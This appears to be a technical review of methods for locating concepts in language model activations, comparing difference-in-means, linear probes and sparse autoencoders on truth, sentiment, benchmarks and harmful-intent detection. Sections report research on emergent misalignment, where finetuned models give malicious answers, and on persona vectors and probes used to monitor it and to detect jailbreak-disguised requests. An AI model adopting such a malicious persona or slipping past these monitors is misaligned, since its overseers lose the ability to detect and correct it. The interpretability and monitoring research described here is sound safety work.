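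In the two larger models, truth directions transferred well between topics. Probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, regardless of training method. Difference in means was about as accurate as logistic regression in these models and less accurate in the 7B model. In the 13B model, however, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction and "smaller than" statements along the opposite one. In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated along the same direction.

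Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature such as "close association" could explain this. Suppose truth adds a vector t to an activation, and a close association between two names, like Paris and France, adds a vector a. Among city statements, the true ones contain associated names, so the difference in means between true and false statements is t + a. Among negated statements, the false ones contain associated names and the true ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") don't, so the difference is t − a. With equal numbers of both kinds of statement, a cancels and the difference in means is t.

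### Moving the model's answers

For the steering test, Marks and Tegmark showed the models two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one, and then added or subtracted a truth direction. None of the directions came from the Spanish dataset. On their scale, 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. Each cell gives the false-to-true result first, then the true-to-false result.

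| Training texts | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
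| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The difference in means had a large advantage over logistic regression only in the 13B model. Its average effect there, over the four true/false training sets, was 0.72, compared with 0.24 for logistic regression, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model the averages were 0.83 and 0.79, and logistic regression did better in two of the eight comparisons.

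Part of it may also come from the length of the step. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it moved the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that vector's own probe. For the difference in means, the scaled vector is δ. For any other direction, the step is shorter than δ by a factor equal to the cosine of the angle between them. In the formality example, where the average negative text lies at (−2, 0) and the average positive text at (2, 0), the logistic probe's step is (2, −2). It moves the average negative text to (0, −2), which is halfway to the positive average along the concept's axis. A weaker effect in this test could therefore be due to a worse direction or a shorter step.

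The last row of the table is for the difference in means between likely and unlikely text. In the 13B model, this direction steered truth judgements almost as well as some of the truth directions did, although it classified true and false statements poorly. Marks and Tegmark point to the Spanish dataset, in which truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, as a possible explanation, but they list the result among their open questions. The result shows that a direction can change a model's answers about truth without representing truth. Because their statements are simple and uncontroversial, the experiments also can't distinguish a direction for "true" from one for "commonly believed".

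### Where truth directions break down

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) extended the city statements and added arithmetic. They trained logistic probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their results are therefore more about whether a shared truth direction exists than about which method finds it best.

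In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for plain city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but on negated statements its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Bürger and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that truth occupies two directions, one that works for all statements and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between them depends on the layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. A difference in means computed from affirmative statements at an early layer may therefore capture mostly the association vector a.

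Probes trained on simpler statements did poorly on harder ones, and choosing a better layer didn't fix this. In one test, the model had to judge sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but a probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. Probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth directions in the early and middle layers were almost at right angles to those found without the question. But probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to simple facts when the prompts included such instructions.

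Other evidence is more favourable to a general truth direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested probes including the difference in means, and found that the direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction are more alike in more capable models. This agrees with the change between LLaMA-2 13B and 70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, the directions in Bao and Zhang's study transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement, but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

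### Reading knowledge that the output contradicts

A truth direction would be most useful where nobody can trust the model's answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such a case with known answers in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They finetuned eight models (trained them further on a small dataset) to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Repeating this on 12 datasets gave 96 finetuned models.

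In their hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that follows Bob's errors scores an AUROC of 0.53 on this test, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scores 0.87. They measured how much of the gap between these scores each probe closed. Difference in means did relatively poorly on data like its training data, but here it closed 69% of the gap, compared with 68% for logistic regression and 60% for Fisher's discriminant. Logistic regression on pairs of activations, one with "true" and one with "false" appended to the question, did best, at 75%.

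The two methods tied overall but differed on particular tests. When Mallen and colleagues moved only from Alice to Bob and kept the difficulty the same, logistic regression closed 81% of the gap and the difference in means 76%. The difference in means did better when moving from easy questions to hard ones. It was also more sensitive to how the models had learned their errors. Most of the models had learned them through a small add-on to their weights. When Mallen and colleagues finetuned all the weights instead, the score for the difference in means fell from 68% to 57%, while the score for logistic regression fell from 68% to 63%. These results support EleutherAI's remark that the difference in means copes well with new kinds of text, but it isn't the most robust choice in every case.

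Mallen and colleagues also edited the models' activations by reflecting them across the plane at right angles to each probe direction. Reflecting along the difference in means changed the answers much more than reflecting along the other two directions. The size of the edit again depends on the direction, because the class averages lie furthest apart along δ and a reflection moves them by the full distance between them. The effect was also fairly small in the middle layers, where the difference in means had transferred best, so the direction's causal role can explain at most part of its robustness.

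### Sentiment found in five ways

For sentiment, the choice of method made less difference. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote short film reviews from a template with either positive or negative words, and recorded the activations above the adjectives. They then found a direction in each of five ways:

- the difference in means
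- logistic regression
- the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most
- k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters without labels and takes the vector between their centres
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it changes the model's output as much as possible

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference in means had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the logistic direction and between 0.83 and 0.95 with the other directions.

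Tigges and colleagues tested the directions in another model, Pythia 1.4B. They took two reviews with opposite sentiment and replaced one activation's component along the direction with the other's. On template reviews with new adjectives, this reversed the model's prediction in 82% of cases for the difference in means, 86% for logistic regression and 100% for DAS. On sentences from real reviews, it did so in 17% of cases for both the difference in means and logistic regression, 54% for DAS and under 1% for a random direction.

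Difference in means and logistic regression performed similarly, as expected from two directions that nearly coincide. DAS had an advantage because it uses the model's responses as well as the labels, but it requires training through the model and a way to score the output.

K-means recovered a sentiment direction without any labels, and swaps using that direction reversed 73% of the template reviews and 15% of the real ones. But the researchers had chosen adjectives that differed mainly in sentiment, so their choice of texts largely took the place of labels. In a mixed sample of web text, the same procedure might instead separate code from prose, or one language from another.

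The study's results also matter for choosing which tokens to average over. Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on real reviews, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. As with the full stops in the truth experiments, the model stores a summary of a clause at its punctuation, so averaging only over emotional words would miss it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) averages over all tokens instead, and compares directions for emotions against a difference in means.

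### Misalignment that spreads, studied from both sides

None of the experiments so far used a sparse autoencoder. In 2025 two groups studied emergent misalignment, one with a sparse autoencoder and one with a difference in means. Betley and colleagues discovered this phenomenon by finetuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. The finetuned model also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

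Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by finetuning on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then ran the model on 44 test questions before and after finetuning, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity rose most. They steered the original model with each of these, had a language model grade the answers, and kept the 10 latents that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

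The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its decoder direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned to represent such characters from its original training text, and that finetuning on bad advice strengthens these representations, which affects behaviour far beyond the advice.

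The latents also separated kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did cause factual errors. A single misalignment vector would combine these effects. But the latents' descriptions would have been a poor guide to choosing them, since two of the ten respond to mixed fiction and to first-person narrative, which don't suggest misalignment. Wang and colleagues identified the latents by their effect on the output.

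The dictionary needed no labels, but the search used a lot of supervision: a known bad behaviour, questions that elicit it, a grader, and a copy of the model from before the change. The first stage of the search subtracts averages, as difference in means does, but on latents instead of raw activations. A version that compared activity on the finetuning data instead of the test questions still ranked the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents in the top 100. Someone reading through the latents in order might have noticed them, but would still have needed steering experiments to show that they affected the model's behaviour.

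In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) finetuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, after which 18.8% of its answers were misaligned. Without using a second network, they computed the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers at each of the model's 48 layers, using all answer tokens. The direction from this model also removed misaligned behaviour from other finetuned versions, including some trained on different datasets.

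Soligo and colleagues also showed that two directions can be related even when their cosine similarity is close to zero. They finetuned a simpler model with small adapters, each of which adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations. These vectors also cause misalignment, but their cosine with the difference in means at the same layer was only 0.04. Removing the difference in means from the activations at layer 24 reduced misalignment by 76%, and removing it from the adapter's vector reduced misalignment by 30%. The two directions therefore share a component that contributes to misalignment. One explanation the researchers give is that both also contain a lot of irrelevant material, which lowers the cosine.

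The two groups used different models and different graders, so their results don't show which direction steers better. Wang and colleagues judged that their research went faster with the autoencoder than with simpler methods. It gave them readable hypotheses about what the finetuning had changed. Soligo and colleagues found a direction that removes the behaviour across models, using a small fraction of the computation, but it came without an explanation.

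Both lines of work have continued. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders to compare four open-weight models before and after finetuning, and again found latents for sarcasm, deception and jailbreak personas. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. A search of a million web documents for texts that activate these latents found stories about villains and domination, as the persona explanation predicts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) isolated a representation of general misalignment that developers could use for monitoring.

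### Traits defined by a description

Soligo and colleagues needed a misaligned model to supply the positive examples. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, showed how to produce the examples from a short description of a character trait. A language model uses the description to write pairs of instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it, along with questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector is the difference in means between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The main traits in the paper are evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts.

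This is still a labelled method, but the labels come from the instructions and an automatic grader, so no person has to sort texts. One possible confound is that all the positive answers follow an instruction to play a role. If the role-playing differs between the two groups, the vector will include that difference as well as the trait. A model that becomes sycophantic through training has received no instruction to play a role.

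Chen and colleagues tested persona vectors on finetuned models. The shift in a model's activations along a persona vector correlated strongly with how much its behaviour had changed. They could also use the vectors to flag training data likely to cause such changes. According to *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, persona vectors can be used to monitor and control emergent misalignment, and they transfer across the datasets that cause it.

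Wang and colleagues had reported a similar use for their toxic persona latent. It became more active when only 5% of the finetuning data was bad, although the test questions showed no misalignment at that level. Misalignment appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Both kinds of direction can therefore show a change in a model that a standard test would miss, provided someone has already identified the trait to watch.

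### Inputs that move the wrong way

Most of the steering results above are averages over many inputs, and an average can be good even when steering fails on some of them. For example, if steering shifts four answers toward the target by 4, 3, 2 and −1, the average shift is 2, even though the last answer moved away from the target.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering separately for each input. They computed differences in means for dozens of behaviours from multiple-choice questions, then recorded how the model's preference for the target answer changed with the steering factor. Results varied widely between inputs, and for some behaviours steering shifted the preference the wrong way on close to half of them. Part of the variation came from confounds in the answer format. For instance, a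 vector could partly encode a preference for answering "A" over "B", and so work better on questions where "A" was the target.

Steering changes a linear score of the activation by the same amount for every input, so a linear score can't explain these reversals. The later layers must respond differently to the same change depending on the input, so the theorems' worst-case guarantee doesn't hold for individual inputs in a real model.

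Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict whether steering would succeed. They collected activations with seven kinds of prompt, none of which was clearly best. All seven gave vectors that worked on average, but the effects varied widely between inputs and often went in the wrong direction. Two properties of the training activations did predict how well steering worked.

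One predictor is agreement between the matched pairs of texts. Each pair has its own difference vector, and steering works better when these vectors point in similar directions. For example, pairs with differences of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have an average of (3.5, 3.5), which is within about 8 degrees of both. Pairs with differences of (5, 0) and (−3, 4) have an average of (1, 2), which is 63 degrees from both and so represents neither pair well. The other predictor is how far apart the positive and negative activations are relative to their spread. Both predictors take little compute because the method already needs the activations.

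Tan and colleagues found that how well steering works depends largely on the behaviour, since behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in another. Steering vectors often still worked when the prompt changed, but for several behaviours a reasonable change of wording made them fail. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts.

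### Concepts chosen because they work

These reliability results matter for interpreting the earlier successes, because researchers didn't pick truth, sentiment and misalignment at random. Marks and Tegmark wrote statements whose truth the models were very likely to know, and kept other variation low. That was a sensible way to test whether a truth direction exists at all, but the later failures on counting and arithmetic show how much the result depended on the choice of statements. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward, since the bad behaviour was already known, easy to grade and caused by a brief finetuning. Researchers who find no usable direction for a concept also have less reason to publish.

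A collection of successes can show that a method is able to work, but it is weak evidence of how often the method works. This is also true of sparse autoencoders. One dictionary with 2.1 million latents contained a useful direction for misalignment, but we can't infer from this how many other concepts the dictionary would have missed. To estimate a success rate, researchers need to list the concepts before they know the results, and to compare the two methods, they need to run both on the same texts and the same model.

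## Benchmarks of concept detection

AxBench compares difference in means and sparse autoencoders on a list of concepts that Wu and colleagues fixed in advance. Its scores still depend a good deal on where the concepts and texts came from.

### How AxBench builds its data

The concepts are automatically generated descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of them for each of four model layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training texts, some with the concept and some without it. The difference in means and the linear probe both get their directions from these texts.

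The evaluation uses new texts, including hard negatives, which contain words related to the concept but use them in another sense. For baseball, a hard negative might describe bats in a cave. The training texts include no hard negatives, so a method that has learned to detect only the word "bat" should make mistakes on them in the evaluation.

The basic sparse autoencoder entry uses no training texts. Its score for each concept is the activity of the latent whose description supplied that concept. Taking concepts from these descriptions favors the autoencoder, because each concept on the list supposedly has a latent that represents it. A list from another source would include concepts that no latent represents.

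The disadvantage is that a good latent can score poorly because its description is wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from another Gemma Scope dictionary. One latent distinguishes places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description is "names of researchers and scientific authors". If AxBench had used this description, the language model would have written texts about researchers rather than Italy, and the latent would probably have scored poorly.

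### The scores

Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* gives the mean AUROC over the 500 concepts at each site. These are the entries that matter most here:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
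| SAE-A (latent chosen with labels) | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| SAE (latent chosen by description) | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

The difference in means has the highest average of the 12 methods on the leaderboard, but it is practically tied with the linear probe. In the larger model, it leads the probe by 0.022 at layer 20 and trails it by 0.021 at layer 31. In theory, a probe can detect concepts better than the difference in means by using how coordinates vary together, as Fisher's discriminant does. But 144 texts are probably too few to learn much about how these models' thousands of coordinates vary together.

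The latents chosen by description do far worse than the difference in means. They rank a random negative text above a random positive one about 30% of the time, compared with 6% for the difference in means. Their score is only slightly above the 0.652 of principal component analysis.

### Choosing the latent with labels

SAE-A uses the same dictionary but ignores the descriptions. For each concept, it selects the latent that best separates the labelled training texts and tests it on the evaluation texts. This raises the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap to the difference in means. SAE-A uses the labels only to select the latent and doesn't change its encoder direction, which was learned without labels.

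So the dictionary usually contains a latent that detects the concept fairly well, and the basic entry scores low mostly because it uses the wrong latent. The original description may have been wrong or incomplete. Or several latents may respond to related things, and the one that supplied the concept isn't the best of them.

SAE-A still misranks about 8% of pairs, compared with 6% for the difference in means. Anyone with enough labels to run SAE-A could instead subtract two averages and get a slightly better detector without an autoencoder. There would have to be a reason other than accuracy to prefer the latent, for example that the other passages that activate it help to explain what it detects.

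The comparison with the basic entry is also uneven because a language model wrote both the training texts and the evaluation texts, presumably with similar habits in each. For example, it might tend to mention a concept in the first sentence, or write more formally when it has to include one. The difference in means can reflect these habits as well as the concept, which would help it detect the concept in the evaluation texts. An autoencoder latent chosen by its description doesn't have this advantage. SAE-A has some of it, because the search can favour a latent that happens to respond to the generator's style.

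### How much of this is vocabulary?

A bag-of-words classifier is a useful check because it does not use the language model's activations. It learns only from how often each word occurs in a text, ignoring the order. Its average AUROC is 0.914, almost the same as SAE-A's, and it beats SAE-A at two of the four sites. The difference in means beats it at all four, but only by 0.009 to 0.051.

AxBench seems to be largely a test of vocabulary. Texts written to include a concept tend to use the same few words for it, and counting words still works as a detection method despite the hard negatives. A direction could therefore do well by responding to "pitcher", "inning" and "home run", without representing baseball more abstractly. AxBench can't be used to distinguish these possibilities. It provides even less evidence about concepts with no characteristic vocabulary, such as whether a statement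 is true or whether the user means harm.

The word counts also show roughly how much the choice of concepts matters. They don't depend on the model or the layer, but their scores range from 0.904 to 0.931 across the four sites because each site has its own list of concepts. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two layers in the table may therefore be unrelated to the layers.

### From token scores to a text score

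All the methods based on activations score individual tokens, so the benchmark has to combine the token scores into one score for the text. The AxBench paper describes this pooling step in one place as taking the maximum and in another as taking the mean. Wu and colleagues published instructions with their code that give the commands for the detection test but don't show which kind of pooling produced the scores.

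Whether a text is scored by the maximum or the mean of its token scores can change how it ranks. Suppose a positive text mentions the concept once, so that its four tokens score 0, 0, 0 and 8, while every token of a negative text scores 3. The maximum ranks the positive text higher, 8 to 3, but the mean ranks it lower, 2 to 3. A latent that is inactive on most tokens and strongly active on one will tend to do better with the maximum.

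Kantamneni and colleagues give an example of how much pooling can affect detection scores for sparse autoencoders. One of their tasks is to recognise places in the same US time zone as Chicago. Classifiers trained on latents scored 0.946 when they used each latent's maximum over the prompt and 0.785 when they used its mean. Unlike AxBench's classifiers, these combine many latents, but a sparse autoencoder's detection score is still hard to interpret without knowing the pooling method.

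### Rare concepts

Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a detector can have a high AUROC even when most of the texts it flags don't contain the concept. Suppose a detector catches 90% of positive texts and wrongly flags 5% of negative ones. With 100 texts of each kind, it flags 90 correctly and 5 incorrectly. With 100 positive texts and 10,000 negative ones, it flags 90 correctly and 500 incorrectly, so only 15% of the flagged texts contain the concept. AUROC is the same in both cases because it compares one positive text with one negative text at a time.

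Wu and colleagues repeated the test with 100 negatives for each positive, to imitate settings where fewer than 1% of texts contain the concept. The order of the methods didn't change much, and sparse autoencoders still did poorly. A latent that stays at zero on most text produces fewer false alarms only if it stays at zero on the texts that lack the concept.

### A test on 113 existing datasets

The concepts in AxBench come from an autoencoder and the texts from a language model. Kantamneni and colleagues instead gathered 113 datasets with two classes each. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, telling whether one sentence follows logically from another, finding happy tweets and identifying basketball players by name. Prompts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the test sets contain 1,945 examples on average. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

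Their sparse autoencoder classifiers, which they call SAE probes, can use many latents at once. To build one, they

- run the activation at the last token of each prompt through the encoder
- compute each latent's average value over the positive training examples and over the negative ones
- keep the k latents with the largest absolute difference between these averages
- train a logistic regression on the k latents, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero

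The classifier is easier for a person to interpret with k = 16 but performs better with k = 128. The selection step resembles the way Wang and colleagues narrowed down their misalignment latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the SAE probes with five kinds of classifier trained directly on activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main principal components, a method that looks up the most similar training examples, an ensemble of decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. They used mean differences to select the latents but didn't include the difference in means as a baseline, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. The difference in means tied with a linear probe on AxBench, but each method did better in some of Mallen and colleagues' tests on quirky models, so the difference in means might do better or worse than logistic regression on these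 113 tasks.

### The quiver test

With several autoencoders and several values of k, an SAE probe will perform best on some datasets by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether having SAE probes available would help a practitioner who doesn't know in advance where they perform best. They call their solution the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow.

For each dataset, they choose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training, and record its AUROC on separate test data. Then they add the SAE probes to the set of methods, choose again and see how the test AUROC changes.

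For example, suppose logistic regression scores 0.93 in validation and 0.92 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.94 in validation and 0.90 in the test. A practitioner who picks the method with the higher validation score will choose the SAE probe and get 0.90 instead of 0.92. This happens because the SAE probe's validation score overestimates its test score by more than logistic regression's does.

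With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since an autoencoder discards some information and a plain classifier can learn well from so many examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes to the quiver at once makes it more likely that one will score best in validation by overfitting. But they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe again did worse. They picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have hurt the autoencoders. But they also looked at test scores when choosing autoencoders and values of k, which may have helped the autoencoders.

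More surprisingly, SAE probes in this preliminary search worked better with autoencoders that have more latents active per token, while dictionary size made little difference. The probes also improved on almost every dataset as k, the number of latents they used, grew. Adding another hundred latents would help little if each concept had one clean latent.

When the main tests were repeated on Llama-3.1-8B with a different collection of autoencoders, SAE probes clearly beat the baselines on a few datasets, but not on average.

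### Scarce, lopsided and wrong labels

The case for SAE probes is stronger when labels are poor. A plain classifier can choose any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. With only ten examples, many directions will separate the classes, and the classifier may pick a bad one. If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, limiting the classifier to a few of them should rule out most of the bad directions. This benefit could outweigh the information lost in the encoding.

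Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the number of training examples in steps from 1,024 to 2. In another experiment, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in both training and test data. Adding SAE probes to the set of probing methods did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting.

The procedure chose SAE probes more often under these conditions, on up to 40 datasets. But with very few examples, several methods often get a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe, so being chosen is weak evidence that a probe is good when data are scarce.

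In the label-noise test, up to half of the training labels were flipped at random. Validation scores can't be used to choose the best method here, because the validation labels also contain errors. The test therefore compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, which used 128 latents from a dictionary of about 16,000. The SAE probe did better on many individual datasets but had no advantage on average, and it performed poorly as the noise increased.

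### When the texts change

Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression generally did better than an SAE probe when the test texts differed from the training texts, another case where SAE probes had been hoped to have an advantage. They used eight datasets. They changed the language of three, and in three others they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The other two were existing datasets with harder versions of a grammar task and a logic task.

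One task, deciding whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", shows what went wrong. A single latent, described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", classifies English sentences almost perfectly, but its AUROC falls to 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responds most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French. The description fits the latent's behaviour on English text but omits its dependence on language.

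They also checked whether the SAE probes had picked up latents that matched the training data only by coincidence. They took the eight best latents on three of the tasks, had OpenAI's o1 model rank their descriptions by relevance, and removed the less relevant ones. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the third task needed all eight latents. These gains are small compared with the drop caused by altering the texts, so irrelevant latents don't explain most of that drop.

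The ranking shows a problem with relying on descriptions. For the living room task, o1 gave the lowest rank to a latent described as representing scientific experiments and laboratory equipment. Yet on the French sentences this latent scored 0.648, the highest of the eight and slightly above the living room latent. Either its description is inaccurate or it detects some accidental pattern in the French test set.

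Eight datasets is a small sample, and the result for "living room" depends on what this dictionary learned. A larger model, or an autoencoder trained on more French, might have a latent for living rooms in any language. Still, logistic regression usually found a direction that transferred better, even though it was trained only on the English examples.

### Harmful requests in disguise

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a closer test of this kind on a task with practical value, in which a classifier had to tell whether a chatbot user wanted to do harm. The classifier's answer should stay the same if the user adds a jailbreak, text meant to get around the model's safety training.

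The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. It also included harmful requests modified with four jailbreaks, and harmful-looking requests made innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. The shifted test set had requests from other sources, two new jailbreaks and new innocent transformations, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. It also included harmless questions that models often refuse because they sound dangerous. The training set had 4,046 examples and the shifted test set had 3,850.

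A linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the shifted test set. This surprised Smith and colleagues, who had expected harmful intent to be a difficult concept. With the probe scoring this high, the autoencoders could at most have tied with it.

A single sparse autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training set. Classifiers using about 20 latents could, and they did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but their performance fell more than the linear probe's on the shifted test set. Smith and colleagues had predicted the reverse because they thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

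The original autoencoders had learned from ordinary text instead of conversations, so Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new autoencoders on chat data from scratch gave similar results.

Part of the remaining gap comes from information that the autoencoder loses. To measure this, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations x̂, so that the classifier wasn't limited to a few latents. AUROC was lower than with probes on the original activations by only 0.0018 on test data like the training data, but by 0.048 on the shifted data. When the autoencoders were trained further on chat, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039.

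A sparse autoencoder could plausibly miss a concept because its loss function mainly rewards rebuilding the parts of an activation that are large and common. The autoencoder can drop a small component that matters only for recognising harmful intent in an unusual prompt, because doing so adds little to the squared error.

### What the DeepMind result can support

Smith and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't capture it in a few latents. The dictionary may lack some of the directions it needs, or represent them badly. It may also have latents for accidental patterns in the training data that are as clean as those for the real ones, in which case a probe limited to a few latents could still rely on the accidental patterns. The researchers suspect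 a mixture of these reasons and are no longer sure whether even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on new kinds of text.

Using the autoencoder to clean up the data also helped the linear probe, which complicates the comparison. While inspecting the latents that best separated the two classes in an early version of the data, Smith and colleagues noticed one for question marks. The harmless set included questions, but the harmful examples were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other differences in format before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned them too and done worse on the shifted test.

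They conclude that sparse autoencoders have some use but that researchers had probably invested too much in them, and their team gave fundamental work on them a lower priority. They based this on several negative results by different groups and say that their own probing result wouldn't have been enough on its own. In another of these results, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

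As with the 113 datasets, the labelled method here is a trained probe, so the 0.999 result may not hold for the difference in means. Smith and colleagues used mean differences only as one of two ways to choose latents. The other, logistic regression with a sparsity penalty, gave similar results.

### Results in favour of sparse autoencoders

Some researchers have found an advantage for SAE classifiers. In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used SAE latents to detect questions related to biological weapons in a synthetic dataset. The SAE probes in this study did slightly better than probes on raw activations, according to Kantamneni and colleagues. Bricken's group took each latent's maximum activation over all tokens of the prompt, so that a classifier could detect a concept wherever it occurred.

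Kantamneni and colleagues think the baseline may have been too weak, because Bricken's group took the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations, as it did for the latents. Taking the maximum makes sense for latents, where a high value means that something is present. But Elhage and colleagues showed with their rotation argument that a single coordinate of the residual stream needn't mean anything, so its maximum needn't either.

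A fairer baseline needs some other way to use the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe with two vectors, q and v:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector v scores each token for the concept, as in an ordinary linear probe, and q sets how much weight the token gets. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the scores that can concentrate on the most informative tokens.

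They ran the comparison on 60 of their datasets. When both sides used only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could take maximums over the prompt and the baselines still used only the last token, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines were given the weighted probe. On a hate speech dataset, for instance, logistic regression on the last token scored 0.722, the better of two SAE probes with maximums scored 0.788, and the weighted probe scored 0.812.

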